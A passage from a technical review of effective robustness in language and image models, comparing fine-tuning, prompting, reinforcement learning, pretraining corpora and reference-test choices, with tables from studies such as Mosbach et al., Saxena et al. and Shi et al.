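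The model with a new output layer kept its pretrained weights unchanged, yet its ρ on ImageNetV2 almost disappeared, so overwriting those weights cannot explain the loss there. The same is true of language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which were no more robust than fully fine-tuned ones. But the average over the five sets fell by 0.8 points when only the output layer was trained and by 4.8 when the whole model was, so changing the pretrained weights may well have reduced robustness further on the harder shifts. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) later compared seven fine-tuning methods and found the reverse order, with the lowest OOD accuracy (61%) from training only the output layer and the highest (73%) from full fine-tuning. These scores are not adjusted for ID accuracy, though.

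Small changes in the training settings also have a large effect on robustness. Wortsman and colleagues found that a tenfold change in the learning rate could change ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but accuracy on shifted data by as much as 8. Since ID accuracy was almost the same, nearly all of the change on shifted data was a change in ρ. The results of a study that fine-tunes each model with one group of settings may therefore reflect those settings as much as fine-tuning in general.

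Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classifiers, although they expected the method to work on language too. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Long fine-tuning on worked solutions makes a model's answers more alike, which is a disadvantage when it has several attempts at a problem. After averaging, the model was more likely to solve problems from AIME24, a mathematics competition, in at least one of several attempts. This does not show that averaging gives language models effective robustness, because the result concerns the variety of answers rather than OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy.

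### Prompting and fine-tuning the same model

Mosbach and colleagues removed the difference in size by using the same seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, for both methods. They fine-tuned the models with prompts, using "Yes" and "No" as the possible answers. Both methods used the same number of examples, usually 16. Because both are sensitive to the choice of examples, each experiment was repeated with ten random sets.

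The models learned language inference from either MultiNLI or RTE, a smaller dataset with two labels, and were tested out of distribution on the part of HANS where the two sentences share their words. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average fine-tuned model scored on HANS than the average in-context model.

| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MultiNLI |
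|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | OPT 1.3B | +2 | +1 |
| OPT 2.7B | OPT 2.7B | +3 | +1 |
| OPT 6.7B | OPT 6.7B | +12 | +9 |
| OPT 13B | OPT 13B | +11 | +8 |
| OPT 30B | OPT 30B | −2 | 0 |
| OPT 30B | OPT 350M | −9 | −7 |

The last row compares models of different sizes, as earlier comparisons did, which makes prompting look much more robust. At equal size, fine-tuning usually matched or beat prompting. When the experiment was repeated on RTE with Pythia, another family of models, fine-tuning led by 8 points at 6.9 billion parameters and 6 points at 12 billion.

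Mosbach and colleagues report ID and OOD accuracy but did not fit a baseline trend. With 16 examples, fine-tuning and prompting had similar ID accuracy, so comparing their OOD accuracy roughly controls for ID accuracy. The comparison suggests that with very few examples, fine-tuning did not make these models less robust than prompting did.

However, the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. On HANS, most of the prompted models scored close to what they would get by always giving the more common answer, so the middle rows compare a fine-tuned model that had learned something with a prompted one that had hardly learned the task. The 30-billion-parameter model was the first to do well when prompted. It scored 2 points higher than its fine-tuned version with examples from RTE and about the same with examples from MultiNLI. The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning does better at this size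 goes beyond what these averages show. A third experiment, on whether two questions mean the same thing, was uninformative because only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better than always choosing the more common answer.

The choice of checkpoint also affects the result. The averages above come from the checkpoints with the highest ID accuracy. When the researchers instead chose those with the highest accuracy on HANS, smaller models also appeared to generalise well. Selecting checkpoints this way uses test labels, but it can work with only a few. For one 13-billion-parameter model, 50 labelled OOD examples were enough to identify the good checkpoints, and accuracy on those 50 had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full set.

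These results do not contradict the decline in ρ that Awadalla and colleagues found in question answering. Their models with few-shot prompt fine-tuning were also above the baseline, but training on hundreds or thousands of examples lowered ρ. Mosbach and colleagues used at most 128 examples. As the number grew, their larger models improved on HANS, while the smallest ones improved only on the ID test. The larger models may still have lost some ρ as they improved.

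### Overspecialisation from the prompt

If examples cause overspecialisation, examples in a prompt might cause it too. Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar (2025), in *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification*, tested six families of open models on data that differed from the examples in the prompt, such as text from a new domain, text in a different dialect and deliberately difficult inputs. Accuracy fell significantly from its in-distribution level, and it fell further as the number of examples rose.

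This resembles what happens to ρ when a model is fine-tuned on more data, but here no weights changed, so nothing was overwritten. The models seem to have relied on features of the examples that did not carry over to the new data. Zero-shot prompts that described the target data closed the gap. For example, such a prompt might tell the model that it is about to read posts in a certain dialect. Writing one requires knowing what the new data will be like.

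Because the study measures the drop from in-distribution (ID) performance without using a baseline to control for ID accuracy, it does not show whether in-context learning is more or less robust than fine-tuning. It does show that leaving the weights unchanged does not guarantee robustness. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) had already found that replacing the text in the in-context examples with random sentences from another source lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 points for most of the models it tested. In one case, the model did worse than with no examples.

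In-context learning also depends on the pretraining data. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to infer linear functions from examples, and found that they could infer unfamiliar functions only if the training functions were diverse enough.

### Learning new facts from a prompt or by training

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested what a model can do with information it has just received. They either put a training set into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on the same data. Most of the facts used invented words or people, so the model could not have known them from pretraining.

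One dataset contained 3,600 short examples about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in a sentence saying that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model had overspecialised by learning which names came at the end of training sentences, and it chose those names whatever the question was.

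The gap was smaller on other tests. In-context learning had a modest lead on reversed comparisons between nonsense objects (if "femp" are more dangerous than "glon", are "glon" less dangerous than "femp"?) and a larger lead on syllogisms. The researchers also built a more realistic set of 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories of animals and objects. Fine-tuned models could reverse some relations from these articles, perhaps because other facts in them supported the same conclusion. Neither method did well on categories about which the articles gave only one fact.

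The advantage of prompting also depended on the model and the words used in the test. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words substantially lowered accuracy with prompting.

Lampinen and colleagues largely removed fine-tuning's disadvantage by expanding its training data. They had a model read the training text and write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions that followed from it, then added these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the larger set matched in-context learning on the celebrity test and often beat it elsewhere. A model can therefore still use a fact flexibly when it learns that fact through changes to its weights. It seems to matter more whether the fact appears in only one form in the training text.

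These results don't measure effective robustness (ρ), because the tests cover logical consequences of the same facts rather than the same task on text from a new source, and they don't control for ID accuracy. In-context learning also did better than fine-tuning on rephrased training facts, the closest thing to an ID test, so some of its lead on the harder tests may reflect better learning of the material.

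### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The fine-tuning discussed so far is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Developers of current models usually use both. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made an influential case that models trained with RL handle unfamiliar conditions better than models trained with SFT.

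The experiments used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to give directions such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The model first received some supervised fine-tuning, followed by either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

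| Task | OOD accuracy at the start | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Chu and colleagues plot ID and OOD results against the amount of computation and do not match the two methods on ID accuracy. The SFT result is still clear without that control. OOD accuracy collapsed, so unless ID accuracy collapsed too, ρ must have fallen under any baseline that rises with ID accuracy. The RL result is less clear because RL also improved ID accuracy, and a gain of 3 to 11 OOD points might be no more than the ID gain predicts. These shifts also change the correct answer, unlike a shift from encyclopedia articles to product reviews. A model that keeps replying "north" when only "left" and "right" are allowed will score close to zero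 even if its route is correct.

A robotics result shows how much controlling for ID performance can matter. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced an earlier comparison in which robot-control models succeeded on about 75% of OOD trials after RL and 55% after SFT. But the RL models also had a higher ID success rate, 94% compared with 78%. A baseline that passes through the SFT result with a slope of 1 on the logit scale would predict 84% OOD success at an ID rate of 94%, well above RL's 75%. RL would have the higher ρ only if the slope were below about 0.6. Nobody has measured the slope for this task, but the image baselines of Andreassen and colleagues have slopes of 0.83 and 0.92. The 20-point OOD gain is still real and valuable, but it may not reflect greater effective robustness.

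*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to the right comparison because it applied RL to models that had already had SFT on DNA, RNA and protein tasks. Both ID and OOD scores rose, and the OOD scores rose more, by about 5 points on DNA and up to 8 on proteins. The larger OOD gain suggests a higher ρ but does not prove it, because ordinary question-answering models also gained 1.36 raw points on Amazon reviews for each point on SQuAD.

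Some of SFT's losses, though serious, come from the format of the answers rather than from misunderstanding unfamiliar text. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on a single task and tested it on several related ones. All three training recipes that included SFT left it worse overall than the untrained model, and all three that used only RL left it better. The SFT models were producing gibberish on the other tasks, which the strict scoring counted as zero.

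The choice of training examples may also matter. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, attributes RL's advantage to the way it implicitly selects training data. When a model always succeeds or always fails on an example, every attempt earns the same reward and RL learns little, so examples of medium difficulty have the most influence. SFT on data selected for difficulty outperformed RL on OOD tests. This fits the finding that harder fine-tuning examples gave image models a higher peak in ρ, and it suggests that SFT's poor reputation is partly due to its data. On tasks that require new combinations of familiar parts, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) also found that RL was less prone than SFT to copying combinations frequent in training.

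Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, challenge the claim that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only memorises. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, which had only been pretrained, on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little or got worse in other areas, as earlier studies had found. After eight passes, it had also improved on science questions (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench). In between, several out-of-distribution scores dipped before recovering, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that SFT does not generalise.

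| Fine-tuning data | MATH500 (ID) | AIME24 (ID) | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 |
| Mathematics, long solutions | 95.1 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 |
| Mathematics, short summaries of the same solutions | 82.4 | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 |
| NuminaMath, lower-quality solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 |
| Countdown, an arithmetic game, long solutions | 91.5 | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 |

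The results depended heavily on the training data. Training on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game helped more with science than training on short solutions to varied mathematics problems, perhaps because the long solutions show how to check work and backtrack. Training on poor solutions lowered every score in the table. Weaker models gained little from the same long solutions and sometimes lost accuracy even on mathematics.

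Ren and colleagues' OOD tests cover different subjects rather than new sources for the same task, and these experiments do not compare SFT with RL. They report ID scores but do not adjust for them, and the adjustment would depend on which ID test they used. In one experiment, a model trained on 2,500 examples for eight passes scored 13 points higher on GPQA than a model trained on 20,000 examples for one pass, with the same number of training steps. The two models differed by only 2 points on MATH500, where both scored above 92%, so the GPQA gain looks like extra robustness if MATH500 is the ID test. But they differed by nearly 14 points on AIME24, and by that test the gain looks like an ordinary result of being better at mathematics.

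## How the choice of pretraining text affects the trend

A model learns most of what it knows from its pretraining text, so that text could affect robustness at least as much as the fine-tuning data does. Two studies of language models seem to disagree about whether changing the pretraining text changes the trend. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found that it moves the whole trend, while almost nothing else does. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues (2024) found that models pretrained on different text all fall on one line after fine-tuning.

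### Comparing losses instead of accuracies

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss rather than accuracy, and they did not fine-tune their models on any task. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 50% means a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 5% means a loss of 3.00. A model's loss on a text is its average loss over the text's tokens, and lower is better.

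Their main plots show loss on ordinary web text on the horizontal axis and loss on benchmark questions on the vertical axis. To compute benchmark loss, they gave the model each question and measured its loss on the correct answer only, so the wrong options in a multiple-choice test don't affect the result.

The two losses follow a curve that Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) had proposed in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, called a shifted power law:

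L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are a model's losses on the two datasets. E_x and E_y are the irreducible losses, the lowest that models trained on a given corpus could reach with unlimited parameters and data. They are above zero because no text is fully predictable. K and κ set the height and shape of the curve.

This is Held and colleagues' relation between two losses with the irreducible losses added. As before, the exponent reflects how fast one loss falls with more computation compared with the other, and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

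ln(L_y − E_y) = ln K + κ · ln(L_x − E_x)

Suppose that, for one corpus, E_x = 2.0, E_y = 2.5, K = 1.5 and κ = 0.8. A model with a loss of 3.0 on web text should then have a loss of 4.0 on the benchmark. If further training lowers its web-text loss to 2.5, its benchmark loss should fall to about 3.36. Both points are on the same curve, so the trend predicts this improvement. If a model trained on another corpus has a web-text loss of 3.0 and a benchmark loss of 3.7, it is 0.3 below the curve, which is equivalent to positive effective robustness (ρ).

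The researchers fitted each curve to 200 to 800 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from models of different sizes. They first estimated the irreducible losses from how each loss fell with more parameters and training tokens, then fitted K and κ. The curves fit well except at high losses, which occur mostly early in training.

### Changing one factor at a time

The study uses over 6,000 checkpoints, but many come from the same training runs. The researchers trained their own models with up to 420 million parameters on three corpora: FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value), C4 (more general web pages) and a copy of the Pile without its copyrighted material (a mixture of sources such as books, papers and code). They added published models with up to 20 billion parameters. To test the effect of a factor, they compared models that differed in that factor but matched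 in the other main ones.

The effect of each change is measured as the area between two fitted curves. Changing the corpus gave an area of 0.22. Changing the architecture, model size, context length or optimizer settings gave 0.02, and changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, gave 0.01. Because different tokenizers produce different numbers of tokens, loss is measured in bits per byte, which does not depend on how a text is split. The area covers losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte, so 0.22 is an average gap of 0.11. No model can reach a loss of zero on real text, so these areas are better for ranking the factors than for judging how much a corpus matters in practice.

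Some of the null results rest on narrow comparisons. The researchers planned to compare two optimizers, Adam and AdamW, but most of the Adam runs failed to converge, so they dropped them. The remaining runs varied the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Context lengths ranged only from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens. The size comparison is stronger, since models with about 60 to 420 million parameters stayed on the same curve within each corpus.

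Published models trained on the Pile fell on a slightly different curve from those trained on its deduplicated version, so even removing duplicates had an effect. In the image study, however, training on random subsets of ImageNet left models on the same line. This difference makes sense because a random subset keeps the same mixture of data, while deduplication reduces the share of documents that had many copies.

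A group of published models with 1.7 billion parameters fell clearly off the curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' own models, despite using the same corpus and architecture. The published models use weight tying, in which the same table of numbers turns tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into predictions at the output. The researchers suggest that this could explain the gap, but they did not test it. They also cite evidence that gradually adding layers during training changes how loss translates into accuracy. The corpus is the most important factor they found, but it is probably not the only one that can move the curve.

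### Llama and Mamba on the same text

The architecture result is the most surprising one because Llama and Mamba process text so differently. Llama is a transformer, which can directly use every earlier token in its context, while Mamba is a state-space model, which compresses earlier tokens into a running summary. The table compares versions with roughly 420 million parameters each, after about 8 billion tokens of training. HellaSwag tests the ability to predict how an everyday scene continues, PIQA tests physical common sense, ARC-Easy has school science questions, and MMLU has exam questions in many subjects.

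| Model | Corpus | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

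Llama and Mamba models pretrained on the same corpus have nearly the same loss on HellaSwag and PIQA. Their losses differ more on ARC-Easy and MMLU, by up to 0.46, but this difference is usually smaller than the difference between corpora.

The models trained on the Pile and C4 have almost equal losses on FineWeb-Edu text, so we can compare the two corpora directly. C4 gives lower losses on HellaSwag and PIQA, while the Pile gives lower losses on ARC-Easy and MMLU. These differences nearly cancel out, so neither corpus makes a model more robust in general. Averaged over these four tests and ARC-Challenge, a harder science test, Mamba's loss is 4.70 with the Pile and 4.75 with C4.

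Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern using accuracy. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they trained about 1,500 small transformers on FineWeb-Edu, with randomly chosen shapes and training settings. Some had normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, before each block of computation, and others had them after it. When the researchers plotted accuracy on several benchmarks against pretraining loss, both types fell on a common trend. They warn that changing the data breaks this relationship, but they trained every model on FineWeb-Edu, so their experiments support the claim about architecture but don't test the effect of changing the data.

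### One line for fine-tuned models

Saxena and colleagues started from eleven pretrained models: three sizes of OPT, four of GPT-2, a small GPT-Neo, and the 7-billion-parameter models Llama 2, Alpaca and Vicuna. The models' pretraining text included different mixtures of books, stories, news, Reddit posts and the Pile. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of Llama 2 trained further to follow instructions, so the eleven models represent fewer than eleven pretraining corpora.

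The researchers fine-tuned these models on SQuAD and tested them on the four sets from the leaderboard study. They also fine-tuned models on MultiNLI and tested them on SNLI and on the part of MultiNLI drawn from other kinds of text. They used LoRA for the three largest models and trained all the weights of the others.

On each of these shifts, models from different families fell on the same line. Saxena and colleagues had expected each family to have its own line, because image models trained on different data do. They note that their result contradicts the common view that pretraining data influences effective robustness, and suspect that the corpora were too similar to show a difference.

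On Amazon and Reddit, the OOD scores predicted from the trend had a correlation of 0.98 with the real scores. The average error on both tests was 3.61% of the real score, or about 2 points for a model with an F1 of 60. Differences of a point or two between corpora could therefore go unnoticed, but an effect as large as the advantage of in-context learning in Awadalla and colleagues' study would be hard to miss.

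### Estimating the line without labels

These estimates did not use any correct answers for the OOD questions. The method comes from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which studied how often two models give the same answer. Measuring this agreement requires only the models' answers. For question answering, agreement is the F1 score of one model's answer when the other model's answer is treated as correct.

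Baek and colleagues plotted agreement on OOD data against agreement on ID data for many pairs of neural networks, using the probit scale. Whenever the accuracies of the individual models fell on a line, so did the agreements, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. The lines need not have matched, since two models can agree on a wrong answer. The match did not hold for other types of classifiers, such as random forests.

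To estimate OOD accuracy, a researcher fits a line to the agreements and applies it to a model's ID accuracy. On ImageNetV2, the accuracy line has a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, while the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a model with 80% ID accuracy, the accuracy line predicts 68.7% on ImageNetV2, and the agreement line, which is fitted without labels, predicts 70.7%, a difference of 2 points.

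Agreement also helps show when the method is unlikely to work. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, the linear fit is weak for both accuracy (R² = 0.26) and agreement (R² = 0.23). Saxena and colleagues used the method only where the R² for agreement was above 0.95, and all of their language tests met this threshold.

With pretrained models, the method can also fail because copies of one model remain very similar after light fine-tuning and tend to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar data. Their agreement then falls much less than their accuracy does, which puts the agreement line too close to the diagonal. The researchers tried three ways of making the copies differ: starting the output layer from different random values, shuffling the training examples, and training on different random tenths of the data. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the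 real OOD score. The last column is for a collection that combined several pretrained models with random output layers.

| OOD test | Random output layers | Shuffled examples | Different subsets | Several pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6.34 | 10.30 | 16.21 | 3.61 |
| Reddit | 3.48 | 9.59 | 13.94 | 3.61 |
| SNLI | 11.70 | 15.40 | 15.50 | 2.90 |

Random output layers worked best for copies of a single model, apparently because they lead the copies to make different mistakes. They do not guarantee a good estimate, though, and with BERT the estimate for Amazon still had an error of 14.70%. The advice to use them also applies only to models with an added output layer. When GPT-2 was trained to generate its answers as text instead, all three ways of varying the copies gave matching lines.

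The agreement results also suggest that different pretraining corpora don't lead models to make different kinds of mistakes. If they did, pairs of models from different corpora would agree less on OOD data than pairs from similar corpora, and the points would scatter, but the points stayed close to one line.

### Image-text models

Evidence from image models suggests the opposite. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five explanations for CLIP's high effective robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and CLIP's training objective. That objective, a contrastive loss, rewards the model for matching each image with its own caption rather than another image's.

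To test whether captions produce robustness, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same photographs with category labels. Both networks followed roughly the same trend line, far below OpenAI's CLIP models, so using captions instead of labels did not produce robustness when the images stayed the same.

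They then removed most of the language from YFCC, a collection of 15 million Flickr images that does produce robustness when used for training. They pretrained a network on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

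The remaining explanations also failed. Earlier experiments with random subsets had ruled out the number of images as the cause, and contrastive training on ImageNet gave little or no effective robustness. Some prompts raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would have done.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes from its more diverse training images. Their experiments are strong evidence that the choice of images matters, but weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, because YFCC differs from ImageNet in other ways, such as how people selected the pictures.

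### Explaining the disagreement

Nobody has tested the two language-model results against each other, so the following explanations are inferences.

The use of loss probably explains part of the disagreement. A model's loss on a correct answer depends on how likely the model finds the wording and format, as well as on whether it can identify the answer. MMLU answers are usually a single letter. A model that gives equal probability to A, B, C and D, and none to anything else, has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and scores no better than chance. If Mayilvahanan and colleagues used this format, the MMLU losses of 4.5 to 5.3 for models trained on the Pile and C4 show that these models often gave little probability to any of the four letters. Part of FineWeb-Edu's large advantage on MMLU could then come from familiarity with exam formats. On ARC-Challenge, one Mamba model followed the power law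 closely although its accuracy never rose above chance. Fine-tuning on SQuAD teaches every model the same answer format, which would remove this kind of difference between corpora.

But loss cannot be the whole explanation, because the choice of corpus can also affect task scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, another large corpus. At the same loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, but the C4 models did better when models were compared at the same loss on program code. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the 46 tasks in the reanalysis, so a modest effect of the corpus would often be hard to see.

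A more convincing explanation is that the two studies examined different kinds of shifts. The curves in *LLMs on the Line* relate performance on web text to performance on benchmark questions. A corpus with many science pages can improve a model's answers to science questions without much improving its predictions of ordinary web pages, which puts the model on a different curve. Saxena and colleagues compared accuracy on SQuAD with accuracy on the same kind of questions about other text. If a corpus makes a model better at reading comprehension, its scores should rise on both SQuAD and Amazon, and the model will move along the same line. This would also fit Liu and colleagues' finding that, among models with equal SQuAD accuracy, those with more pretraining text did better on BioASQ, which uses medical vocabulary, but not on question answering in general.

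Fine-tuning could also bring models closer together, as it did with image models. Saxena and colleagues found only a weak relation between ID and OOD F1 across checkpoints of OLMo-7B prompted zero-shot. But these checkpoints came from the pretraining of a single model, so differences between corpora cannot explain the scatter, which may come from unreliable answer formats instead. Fine-tuning does not always erase the effects of pretraining, since RoBERTa models pretrained on more text still had a higher ρ on language inference and sentiment after fine-tuning.

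The remaining explanation is the researchers' own suggestion that their corpora were too similar to produce separate lines. This is plausible but can't be enough by itself. Deduplicating the Pile shifted the loss curve, even though the two versions of the Pile are more alike than the Pile and a collection of Reddit posts. Similar corpora can therefore explain the shared line only if F1 after fine-tuning is much less sensitive to the corpus than loss is.

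A direct test would be to take Llama models pretrained on FineWeb-Edu, C4 and the Pile, fine-tune them on SQuAD, and measure both loss and F1 on Amazon and BioASQ. If the choice of corpus changed the trend in loss but not in F1, the choice of measure would explain most of the disagreement. If it changed the trend on BioASQ but not on Amazon, the kind of distribution shift would matter more.

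## Whether the reference test set creates the zero-shot advantage

Awadalla and colleagues found higher effective robustness (ρ) in prompted models than in fine-tuned ones, but they used accuracy on SQuAD as the in-distribution reference. The fine-tuned models had trained on SQuAD, unlike the zero-shot models. Shi and colleagues argue that such a mismatch can raise ρ by itself. Their evidence comes from image models, whose training data they could control.

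### How the choice of reference reverses a ranking

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP-type models trained on YFCC, the Flickr collection that Fang and colleagues had found to produce robustness. They used ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models' line was above the ImageNet models' line except at very low accuracies.

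They then built another reference test from YFCC images, using the Flickr tags to sort the images into ImageNet categories. When they plotted accuracy on this test on the horizontal axis, the ImageNet models' line was mostly the higher one. Both plots used the same models and ImageNetV2 scores.

A model learns some things that help with photographs in general and others that help only with the collection it was trained on, such as which backgrounds are common there. The second kind raises its score on new images from that collection but not on images from another. If the reference test set comes from another collection, the model scores lower on it than a model of equal general ability that was trained on the matching data. The baseline then predicts a lower OOD score for the first model. Its actual OOD score is unaffected, so ρ, the actual score minus the predicted one, goes up.

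Four hypothetical models show the effect:

| Model | Trained on | ImageNet | YFCC | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ImageNet | 70 | 60 | 53.2 |
| B | ImageNet | 60 | 50 | 42.6 |
| C | YFCC | 60 | 70 | 53.2 |
| D | YFCC | 50 | 60 | 42.6 |

Models B and C both score 60% on ImageNet, but C, which was trained on YFCC, scores over 10 points higher on the OOD test, so YFCC training seems to produce robustness. When models are instead matched on YFCC accuracy, as A and D are at 60%, the ImageNet-trained model scores higher on the OOD test by the same amount.

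### A baseline with two reference tests

The remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both reference scores at once:

β(x, y) = expit( w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b )

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two reference tests, and w_x, w_y and b come from a linear regression. On the logit scale, this baseline is a plane instead of a line. ρ is still the actual OOD accuracy minus the predicted OOD accuracy. With w_x = w_y = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the formula predicts all four scores in the table, so every model has a ρ of zero.

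Shi and colleagues needed models with many combinations of scores to fit the plane. They trained some on 5% to 50% of a dataset and others on mixtures of two datasets. Besides YFCC, they used 15 million captioned web images from the LAION collection. The table shows the average ρ of the models whose training data did not match the single reference test, which was CIFAR-10 in the first row and ImageNet in the others. CIFAR-10.2 is a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings.

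| OOD test | Models | R², one reference | R², two references | ρ, one reference | ρ, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | ImageNet | 0.981 | 0.996 | +3.91 | +0.56 |
| ImageNetV2 | YFCC | 0.990 | 0.999 | +1.69 | −0.16 |
| ObjectNet | YFCC | 0.903 | 0.936 | +3.32 | +1.27 |
| ImageNet-R | LAION | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | LAION | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.71 | −1.10 |

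The change is greatest for LAION. ImageNet accuracy alone hardly predicts how well a mixed group of ImageNet and LAION models will do on drawings, but adding LAION accuracy makes the prediction quite good.

The YFCC and LAION models in the table are zero-shot CLIP models. With two reference tests instead of one, the average ρ over four OOD tests fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points for the YFCC models and from 5.96 to zero for the LAION models. These models were used to fit the plane, so models left out of the fit provide a better check. Zero-shot models that other researchers had trained on 400 million LAION images had an average ρ of 22.6 points with one reference test and 1.3 with two. The 1.3 average includes a ρ of 7.5 on ImageNet-R, offset by slightly negative values on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Still, most of the apparent advantage is gone. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot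 CLIP models generally have no more effective robustness than standard image classifiers.

Averaging a CLIP model's weights from before and after fine-tuning kept more of its advantage when a second reference test was added. For models pretrained on LAION, this method had an average ρ of 8.3 points with one reference test and 4.7 with two. The two-test average includes 10.2 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, because it is unclear what counts as the training distribution of an averaged network.

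### What a ρ of zero can hide

A ρ of zero with two reference tests does not prove that the training data made no difference. Suppose training on YFCC raised the OOD scores of models C and D by 0.3 on the logit scale, or about 7 points. A plane with w_x = 0.15, w_y = 0.85 and b = −0.35 would fit the new scores of all four models to within 0.2 points, and ρ would again be close to zero. This happens because the difference between a model's two reference scores nearly identifies its training dataset, so the regression attributes the benefit of YFCC training to YFCC accuracy.

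This helps reconcile the result with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's training images explain its robustness. If LAION contains many drawings, training on it will help a model recognise drawings, and accuracy on LAION images will reflect part of that ability. The model is better at drawings than an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy, but drawings are familiar to it, so its success is poor evidence that it can handle unfamiliar images.

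The method also requires knowing what data each model was trained on, which rules out OpenAI's original CLIP and many current language models. Each training source needs its own reference test, and Shi and colleagues compared only two sources at a time. They assume that the two reference tests resemble each other more than either resembles the OOD test.

The plane also doesn't replace the line when all the models share the same training data. Ranking the LAION models by each version of ρ on ImageNetV2 gave two rankings with a Kendall correlation of −0.49. This measure is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when the order is reversed and around 0 when they are unrelated. Shi and colleagues recommend using both versions in such cases.

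### SQuAD as a reference for prompted models

Zero-shot language models are in a similar position to the YFCC models on the ImageNet axis. In-context models, which see only a few SQuAD examples, are nearly in that position too. At least three things could put prompted models above the baseline.

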